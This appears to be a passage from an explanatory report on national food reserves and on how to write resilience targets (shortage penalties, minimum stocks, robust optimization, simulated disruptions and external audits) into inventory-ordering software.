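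The targets are not comparable. Norway's 82,500 tonnes is enough for three months of the grain people normally eat, or about 550 calories per person per day. The Irish Times' *Why the world has started stockpiling food again* (2026) reports that Sweden is aiming for 3,000 calories a day for every citizen for a year. If that were all grain, it would take about 3.4 million tonnes, which at €200 a tonne would cost €680 million, nearly 13 times the 2026 budget. Germany's reserve of 100,000 tonnes is little more than a kilogram per person, or about a day and a half of food.

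| Country | Reserve | Yearly cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 690,000 tonnes of food and feed | 61.4 million francs | 7 francs |
| Norway | 30,000 tonnes of wheat | 63 million kroner | 11 kroner |
| Germany | 100,000 tonnes of food | €25 million | €0.30 |
| India | 122 million tonnes of rice and wheat (June 2026) | About $2 billion | $1.40 |
| China | More than a year's rice and wheat | 132 billion yuan, including edible oils and other crops | 94 yuan |

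Norway's cost is over 2,000 kroner a tonne, which probably includes buying the grain. Alisher Mirzabaev of the International Rice Research Institute estimated the Indian figure.

### India and China

India and China hold far more than an emergency reserve. On 1 June 2026 the Indian government had 68.4 million tonnes of rice, including unmilled rice, against a target of 13.5 million for 1 July, according to IntelliNews' *India's rice reserves hit record high as wheat stocks reach five-year peak* (2026). It also had 53.4 million tonnes of wheat against a target of 27.6 million. India's stocks are so large because the government buys from farmers at prices it announces in advance. It gives free grain to about 206 million households, according to PRS India's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, and sells more on the open market when prices rise.

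India's public reserve helps people in India more reliably than it helps anyone else. The government banned exports of white rice in 2023 while it held large public stocks. In 2026 the surplus may help importers, because traders expect India to export more rice even if El Niño weakens the monsoon, but whether it does depends on ministers in Delhi.

China raised its 2025 budget for stockpiling grain, oils and other crops by 6.1%. Officials say the stored rice and wheat would last more than a year, but they publish little else about the reserves.

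### Objections to public reserves

Stored grain deteriorates, and officials struggle to sell it at the right time. Glauber told The Irish Times that the maize China stored between 2008 and 2016 became unfit for people to eat, and much of it went to ethanol plants and other industry. India disposed of more than 10 million tonnes of rice in the 2025–26 financial year through open-market sales, ethanol makers and subsidized shops, according to an Indian press report on Rice News Today. Managers can avoid much of this waste by regularly replacing the grain, but only if the reserve is small enough for normal trade to absorb the old stock.

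Governments also use reserves for several purposes at once. Those that try to hold up farmers' prices have to keep buying when harvests are good, and the high price encourages farmers to grow still more. Governments closed many public schemes that had bought more than was useful, according to IATP (2024), an American policy institute. In 2025 the World Bank, the World Food Programme and FAO warned that giving reserves such as Zambia's too many roles strains public budgets (Zambia Monitor, *New report warns Zambia, others against overburdening strategic grain reserves*).

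International schemes to control prices did no better. Governments and producers set up nearly 40 commodity agreements in the 20th century, and only the oil producers' group OPEC still operates, according to *Market Monitor* (2025), the bulletin of the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS). The 1933 wheat agreement collapsed within a year, after a huge harvest that its members could not effectively monitor or limit. Its 1949 successor covered nearly two-thirds of the wheat trade but less than a fifth of production, and never achieved lasting price stability. AMIS recommends using grain reserves only for short emergencies.

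A public reserve can also lead traders to store less. In the earlier example, a trader who buys wheat at $200 a tonne breaks even at $220.50 next year. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a drought that would raise the price to $320, and otherwise the price will be $190. The average price is $222.50, so the trader stores the wheat. If the government promises to sell from its reserve whenever the price reaches $280, the average falls to $212.50, and the trader stores nothing. The government's reserve then adds to the total stock only if it is larger than the amount the trader would have stored.

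If the government promised to sell only above $320, the trader's calculation would not change. In *Rethinking rice reserves*, Mirzabaev, Pede and Basnet (2025) recommend fixed release rules like this. They also recommend keeping emergency stock separate from grain that governments buy to support farmers, and encouraging private storage. The Swiss rule is close to a fixed release rule, since it allows releases only if companies can't meet demand in a severe national shortage.

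The most serious objection to public reserves is that filling them in a bad year can hurt poorer importers. If governments buy an extra 0.5% of the world's grain in such a year, they enlarge the shortage just as an export ban does. With e at 0.2 and half of price changes passing through to domestic markets, the world price rises by 5%. Norway's entire wheat reserve target is about 0.01% of the world harvest, so buying it all at once would raise the price by only 0.1%. India added roughly 9 million tonnes to its rice stocks in the year to June 2026, about 1.6% of world use. Buying that much in a bad year could have raised the price by 16%, but India bought after record harvests had pushed prices to their lowest in years, when farmers needed the extra demand.

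Governments are most eager to build reserves when grain is scarce. In December 2022, Finland decided to buy another two and a half months' worth of grain, after a failed 2021 harvest had left commercial stocks at their lowest in over a decade, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency. Finland is too small for its purchases to matter abroad. But Frederic Neumann, an economist at HSBC, worries about many countries stockpiling at once, because each one that starts gives its neighbours a reason to follow.

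Glauber doubts that most reserves are necessary. He told The Irish Times that trade had adjusted to the blockages in the Suez Canal and Red Sea, and that anyone who wanted wheat during the war in Ukraine could get it. That was true for buyers who could pay. In the small Swiss feed shortage, a rich country had the money and sellers had the goods, but nobody could move them. Miika Ilomäki of Finland's supply agency told the paper that economists may prefer open trade, but every government is responsible for feeding its own people.

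Countries could pool their reserves so that each needs less. Since 2012 the ASEAN countries of south-east Asia have shared an emergency rice reserve with China, Japan and South Korea. Members have earmarked 787,000 tonnes, mostly kept in their own national stores. That is little more than 1% of the rice traded worldwide each year, enough to help after a typhoon but not to replace a large exporter's supply. The European Commission published a stockpiling strategy in July 2025 that aims to coordinate EU members' reserves of food, fuel and medicines. Pooling works as long as members don't all need the grain at once and the countries that store it allow it to be exported.

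## How to write a resilience target into an optimizing system

Whether a government requires a reserve or a company decides to keep one, ordering software will treat it as surplus and run it down unless engineers write it into the program. They can do this by raising the costs that the software minimizes, setting limits that it may not cross, or changing the situations that it trains on.

### A higher penalty for running out

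The simplest method is to raise the cost the system assigns to each missed sale. Under the newsvendor rule, a 95% service level implies that a missing bag of flour costs 19 times as much as a leftover one, since 19 ÷ 20 is 0.95. A grocer who asks for 99% is in effect raising that to 99 times. Online grocers can use the same rule, according to *Subscription-Based Inventory Planning for E-Grocery Retailing* (2024).

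With its AI forecast, the flour shop in the earlier examples keeps 461 bags of safety stock at a 95% service level. Multiplying the penalty for running out by ten raises this to 717 bags, an increase of only a quarter of a day's sales. Covering a three-day stop in deliveries would take about 3,000 bags. If the software's data include only ordinary forecast errors, which almost never add up to three days' sales, the penalty would have to be a 27-digit multiple of the cost of a leftover bag to produce that reserve. If one order cycle in 100 in the data includes a three-day stop, a multiple of about 200 is enough.

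The right penalty for running out of stock is also hard to estimate, because a shop can't see how much customers would have bought if an item had been in stock. Xie and colleagues explain that Alibaba therefore doesn't use shortage costs in its live system. It trains its network on a weighted mix of the share of days ending out of stock and how long goods wait for a buyer. The company can adjust the weight, but it can't work out from 90 days of sales records what weight a month-long port closure would justify.

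Software can also have trouble learning a good ordering rule when shortages are very expensive. In the two-supplier test in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, each missing unit costs 495 per period, and several standard learning methods sometimes produced extremely expensive ordering rules. The test's long delivery delays probably contributed. The paper's own method, which simulates 1,000 periods ahead before adjusting the ordering rule, avoided such failures in every run that started from scratch.

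### Minimum stocks and supplier caps

A minimum stock requires no estimate of how likely or how costly a shortage is, only sales records:

stock ≥ days of cover × average daily sales.

Three days' cover for the flour shop is 3,000 bags. Storing each bag costs 40p a year, as in the earlier sack example, so the reserve costs £1,200 a year, or a third of a penny per bag sold.

The rule suits only food that keeps, since three days' worth of strawberries would spoil. It can also backfire if the software calculates average sales from the last few days. If panic buying raises sales by half, the minimum rises from 3,000 bags to 4,500, and the software orders another 1,500 bags during the shortage. Swiss officials avoid this by basing most compulsory stocks on average demand over three years.

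Buyers can protect themselves against the loss of a supplier with a cap:

each supplier's share of purchases ≤ cap.

Suppose the shop can buy flour at 60p a bag from one mill or 61p from another, and the owner caps each mill's share of the order at 60%. The software orders 400 of the 1,000 daily bags from the more expensive mill, which adds £4 a day, or 0.7%, to the flour bill. If the cheaper mill closes, the shop still gets at least 400 bags a day.

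A cap on each supplier requires data that the shop's purchase records don't contain, because both mills may belong to the same company or buy calcium carbonate from the same French quarry. The cap also leaves a country's total imports unchanged, although import dependence was closely tied to how badly harvest failures hurt a country in the simulations of *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants*.

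### Time to survive and time to recover

Minimum stocks and supplier caps partly substitute for each other, and a method from the car industry shows by how much. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) defines a site's time to recover as how long it takes to return to full operation after a disruption. The time to survive is how long the rest of the system can keep going without loss while that site is closed. According to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, the time to survive should exceed the time to recover at every site in a resilient supply chain.

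For a shop with a main mill and a backup mill that already delivers,

time to survive = stock ÷ (daily sales − daily backup deliveries).

If the main mill takes seven days to recover and the backup delivers 400 bags a day, the shop needs 4,200 bags in stock to cover a shortfall of 600 bags a day. Without a backup it needs 7,000. Every 100 bags a day of reliable backup supply therefore replaces 700 bags of stock.

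Simchi-Levi and his colleagues spent three years applying the method at Ford, which then had about 4,400 direct supplier sites. The software simulated closing each site in turn for its full recovery time and calculated how Ford could lose the least production by moving stock, using other suppliers and idling some plants. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could close without any lost production, while 408 would each cause a very large loss. Some of the largest risks came from cheap parts that Ford's managers had not been reviewing. Calcium carbonate poses a similar risk to British milling. Some larger mills could probably last a week at most without the quarry.

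The method doesn't require estimating how likely a disruption is, because a closed site usually has the same effect whether a flood or a strike closed it. It does need recovery times, which suppliers tend to be optimistic about. If the mill in the example takes 14 days instead of the seven it promised, the shop runs out halfway through and misses another 4,200 bags. Ford therefore first calculated the time to survive, which doesn't depend on the supplier's promise, and then questioned the suppliers for whom it was short.

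A company can also use this method to reduce slack. Supply Chain Dive reports that a long time to survive probably means a company can trim its stock, and that 60 weeks is far more than companies typically need. This is sensible for one company, but if several trim the same product, the country has less of it in a shared shortage.

### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimization chooses the plan whose worst result is the least bad:

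choose the plan with the smallest (highest cost in any case in the uncertainty set).

The uncertainty set is the list or range of cases the planner wants to cover. The planner has to set its limits but doesn't need to know how probable each case is.

Suppose deliveries to the flour shop take four to seven days. A robust plan covers seven days' sales, or 7,000 bags, compared with the 5,930 that the standard formula gave when one delivery in ten took seven days. If the planner also requires the plan to cover a 30-day port closure, the stock grows to 30,000 bags, even if such a closure happens once a century. Without that requirement, the plan doesn't protect against a closure.

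A compromise is distributionally robust optimization, which allows for errors in the probabilities. Suppose a lean plan costs 10 in a normal year and 100 in a disrupted one, while a plan with a buffer costs 15 and 40. The buffer is cheaper on average if more than 7.7% of years are disrupted. A planner who estimates 5% but accepts that the true figure could be 8% would choose the buffer, because at 8% the buffered plan averages 17.0 a year and the lean plan 17.2. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) applies this idea to software that learns to order stock, by training it to do well under the worst changes in demand within a set distance of its training data. The choice of that distance matters as much as the choice of uncertainty set in ordinary robust optimization.

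### Putting weight on the worst years

A planner can also keep the average cost as the goal but give the worst outcomes extra weight. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost across the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the software minimizes

(1 − w) × average cost + w × average cost of the worst 5%.

A lean plan and a buffered plan can be compared over 100 equally likely years, five of them disrupted. The lean plan costs 10 in a normal year and 100 in a disrupted one, an average of 14.5. The buffered plan costs 15 and 40, an average of 16.25. Software that minimizes average cost will choose the lean plan. If it instead minimizes a total that puts 97% of the weight on the overall average and 3% on the average of the worst five years, the lean plan scores 17.07 and the buffered plan 16.96, so it will choose the buffered plan. The two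 plans tie when the weight on the worst years is about 2.8%.

That weight is equivalent to counting a disrupted year about 1.6 times as heavily as a normal one. The buffer then costs 50% more in a normal year and 12% more on average, but 60% less in a disrupted year.

The result depends on how many disrupted years the records contain. In the table, only that number changes, and the costs of both plans stay the same.

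| Disrupted years in 100 | Average cost, lean / buffered | Worst five years, lean / buffered | Weight at which the buffer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.2 / 17.0 | 100 / 40 | None needed |
| 5 | 14.5 / 16.25 | 100 / 40 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 11.8 / 15.5 | 46 / 25 | 15% |
| 1 | 10.9 / 15.25 | 28 / 20 | 35% |
| 0 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 | Never |

If the records contain no disrupted years, the worst 5% of years are ordinary ones in which the buffer only adds cost. A grocer with two years of sales data is likely to have this problem.

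Shakuri and Barzinpour (2024), in *A risk-averse sustainable perishable food supply chain considering production and delivery times*, used CVaR to design a processed-food company's supply chain, and also included shelf life, emissions, jobs and workers' safety. The uncertainty they describe is in retailers' demand, so a design like theirs protects the company more against bad sales than against a closed port.

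Planners don't have to choose the weight in advance. Chen, Kharbeche and colleagues (2024) modelled beef distribution in Qatar, which relies heavily on imported food, in *A simulation-optimization framework for food supply chain network design*. They treated supply and demand as uncertain and scored each design on cost and on an index of how easily people could obtain and afford nutritious food. They kept only the designs that no other design beat on both scores. Officials could then see how much each improvement in access would cost before choosing a design.

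### Training on invented disruptions

A system that learns by trial and error needs disruptions in its training simulator. Robot engineers solved a similar problem with domain randomization, which *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes. In each round of training, they randomly change the simulated robot's weight, friction or sensor noise, so that real conditions are more likely to resemble some of those in training.

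A grocer's engineers could train the software by replaying a past season of sales and, in some rounds, simulating a port closure, late lorries or doubled demand for flour. The software shouldn't be able to predict when the next disruption will come. *Learning to recover* (2026), which trains software to reroute timber lorries, generated new disruptions in each of 50 rounds so that the software couldn't memorize one set.

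Engineers have several ways to invent the disruptions. *The Collaboration Paradox* (2025) tests a simulated supply chain with four fixed events:

- a supplier's production time doubles for 20 days;
- deliveries to the manufacturer take longer for 15 days;
- customer demand rises by half for 20 days;
- 70% of the manufacturer's stock becomes unusable overnight.

*InvEvolve* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, to invent disruptive events and estimate how strongly each would affect demand. This quickly produces varied and plausible events, but the size of each effect is still a guess.

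Simulating disruptions more often than they occur has much the same effect as raising the penalty for running out of stock during one. By Alibaba's trade-off, three extra days of stock pay for themselves only if a three-day interruption happens about every 200 days. Engineers who want that reserve but expect an interruption only every five years could still simulate one every 200 days, about nine times the expected rate. They should record that the higher rate is deliberate, or a later engineer may correct it and remove the reserve.

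The range of simulated disruptions matters as much as their frequency. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains laser-control software on randomly varied simulations (domain randomization), calls choosing the range "an inherently brittle process", because software trained on too narrow a range may fail outside it. If a grocer trains software only on closures of one to five days, the software has not been trained for a 20-day closure. The paper also tests a method that chooses the range automatically, but a grocer would still have to include long closures in the simulator.

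### Tests on groceries and used cars

Maggiar and colleagues tested how learned ordering rules perform under shocks absent from their training data. They trained neural networks on 26 weeks of 2013 sales from the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita, a period without a Christmas. They then simulated orders for 30,000 products over more than three years, including three Christmases and the 2016 earthquake, and assumed that deliveries took five weeks.

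One network, trained on 1,000 products, failed badly when the surge in sales after the earthquake led to stock levels far outside its training data. At those levels its orders were essentially noise, so it kept buying when it had too much, and the extra stock made its next orders worse. A few such failures among 200 networks pulled the average score down to about −735,000, while the typical network scored about 2,200.

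The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty during training. A network lost points if it ordered more when it had more stock, or if it cut its order by more than one unit for each extra unit in stock. The retrained networks avoided the runaway buying, and the typical score was 0.06% higher. In tests on invented products without shocks, the penalty changed profit by between −0.26% and +0.07%. The penalty therefore protected against the software's own mistakes with little effect on profit. But it doesn't add reserve stock, and in one comparison the network with the penalty held less stock than the one without. Long and colleagues similarly describe the spending cap on their LLM agents as a way to block expensive mistakes rather than to improve the agents' judgement.

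In a second test on the same sales records, Maggiar and colleagues compared a network that chose orders directly with a conventional forecast followed by the newsvendor rule. The network earned 0.62% more in the 85 weeks before the earthquake and 0.85% more over all 156 weeks, although it held less stock throughout. This is some evidence that leaner software doesn't cope worse with shocks. But the simulated orders arrived immediately, so the test covered a surge in demand but not a failure of supply.

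Software can also respond to a disruption by changing its plans. *IoT-based Fresh Produce Supply Chain Under Uncertainty* (Seth, Pirnia and Bookbinder, 2025) compared several ways to plan fruit and vegetable deliveries when lorries run late and warm up, including robust and distributionally robust optimization. The paper's own method replanned the route whenever temperature sensors sent new readings. In simulations, it left the produce with over 18% more shelf life than the conventional methods did. Fresh food can't sit in a reserve for long, so this kind of flexibility may be its most useful protection, as long as the lorry has another route to take.

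The largest gains come from a study outside the food sector. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to order and price used cars together. Even without shocks, it earned the highest average profit of all the methods tested. When demand and supply shocks hit at the same time, it earned 9.2% more profit than the best method that adapted only ordering or only pricing, and in a prolonged shock it earned 11.8% more. Part of the gain came from charging higher prices during the recovery. If a grocer's software did the same, it would protect the company's profit by making food less affordable, so a resilience target for food has to limit price rises or measure how much food people get.

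Software can also update its estimate of risk as disruptions happen. In a simulated car-industry supply chain in *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2025), software that raised safety stock after each sign of growing risk had 5.7% lower costs than a fixed rule. It met 95.0% of its service target, against 93.4% for the fixed rule, even though it faced 11 disruptions and the fixed rule only eight. This works when disruptions become gradually more frequent, but it would not help with the first month-long closure, because the software raises its stock only afterwards.

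### Meeting the target with the wrong stock

Software will meet a target in the cheapest way the wording allows. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 bags of flour and 1,000 tins of infant formula a day, and a rule requires three days' stock across all products, or 6,000 packs. Flour is cheaper to hold, so the software stores 6,000 bags of flour and no spare formula. Separate minimums for each essential food would prevent this. The minimums should also specify the form, such as small bags for home bakers rather than bulk flour.

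An average can hide the same problem. In Maggiar and colleagues' second test, the network met more of the demand than the conventional method when products were weighted by sales, but less when every product counted equally. It had apparently let slow sellers run out more often. Gluten-free flour sells slowly, but people with coeliac disease can't replace it with ordinary flour.

A resilience target can leave out workers' skills. According to *SkillChain-Gym* (2026), earlier simulators for training supply-chain software model stock, delivery times and disruptions, but not what workers can do or how they learn and forget. Such a simulator doesn't reward software for keeping staff in practice at taking orders by telephone. *SkillChain-Gym* lets the software pay for retraining.

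### One backup for ten companies

Several companies may rely on the same emergency supplier. In the earlier port closure, each of the ten millers needed 100 tonnes a day, so each could truthfully report that the second port's 300 spare tonnes were three times what it needed, but together they needed 1,000 tonnes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that backup suppliers become congested when a failed supplier served several companies.

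No miller can detect this from its own records, so someone has to test the millers' plans together. Supply Chain Digest (2020) reports that Simchi-Levi has long argued for supply-chain stress tests like those that regulators use for banks. In a joint test, a regulator would apply the same port closure to all ten millers' plans and add up the wheat they expected from each backup port. If the total was more than a backup port could handle, the regulator would credit each miller with only 30 tonnes a day. A miller could earn more credit by paying to reserve capacity.

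The scenarios also need to include shocks that hit several places at once, as real ones do. *Data-Driven Stress Testing of Intermodal Freight Networks Using GAN-Generated Disruption Scenarios* (2026) creates such scenarios from American storm records with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial records and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The artificial years have storms in the same kinds of places as the real years, but somewhat more storms that hit several counties together, so they are a harder test of whether one freight route can substitute for another.

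### Reserves that nobody releases

A minimum stock is slack only if the shop can use it. Suppose the flour shop adds a 3,000-bag minimum to its usual 961 bags, and deliveries stop for three days. If the software treats the minimum as absolute, it sells 961 bags and holds back the rest. Customers are short 2,039 bags, the same as if the shop had no reserve. A manager whose bonus depends on staying above the minimum might make the same choice.

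The target therefore needs a release rule as well as a minimum. The rule could let the software sell from the reserve once deliveries are a day late, or once a public authority declares a shortage. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* suggests a possible trigger, since software that looks for unusual patterns can detect early signs of panic buying. An automatic trigger would be faster than an official's decision but could release the reserve on a false alarm.

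The rule should also set how fast the software refills the reserve. If it orders all 3,000 bags as soon as deliveries resume, the mill gets three extra days' worth of orders while it is still catching up, and other shops may be doing the same. If the refill is spread over 30 days, the shop's daily orders rise by only 10%.

### The disruption nobody put in the test

A stress test that starts from a list of scenarios can miss the one that happens. Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience*, call this "tunnel vision" and propose starting from the loss instead. They assumed a 5%, 20% or 50% fall in American imports of copper wire and worked back through refined copper, unrefined copper and ore, estimating at each stage which countries' losses were most likely to have caused the shortfall.

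Canada was the largest likely source of lost wire at all three levels. At the refined-copper stage, the largest likely source was the United States itself, which a test built around foreign disasters would probably have missed. The estimates of where a loss could start rely on past trade data, so they leave out copper that a country refines and uses at home, and they may miss a combination of losses that has never happened. They also don't identify what would cause a loss.

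A shop could start with an outcome, such as a week without flour, and list its possible causes. The mill might close or run out of calcium carbonate, the drivers might be ill, or the ordering software might fail. A planner who started with a list of floods and strikes could easily leave out software failures, even though they disrupted two British grocers in 2025.

### Checking from outside

Companies often gain too little from a reserve to want one, so they have reason to make a target look easier to meet than it is. They can promise fast recovery times, count stock they have already sold, or choose mild scenarios. If the test scenario is public and never changes, their software can prepare for that scenario alone. Every disruption in *The Collaboration Paradox* starts on day 60 of 150. Software trained on that schedule could build up a reserve by day 59 and hold no spare stock at other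 times.

Outside auditors could make a resilience target harder to game by changing the test scenarios each time and keeping them secret until the test. They could also count stock without notice, place a trial order with the emergency supplier, and compare promised recovery times with those in real outages. A wholesaler that expects to restore electronic ordering within two days should be able to explain why it would recover faster than United Natural Foods, which needed ten days, or Asahi, which needed nine weeks.

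The auditors would also need to know who chose the target and why. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement drawing on the work of 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, says that managers still have to decide which objectives matter and check that the software's assumptions fit the situation. A grocer would therefore need a written record of the shortage penalty, the minimum stocks, the supplier caps and the invented disruptions, naming the person who approved each one. When software retrains every six weeks, an auditor could then tell whether a reserve shrank because somebody decided to cut it or because the last disruption dropped out of the data.
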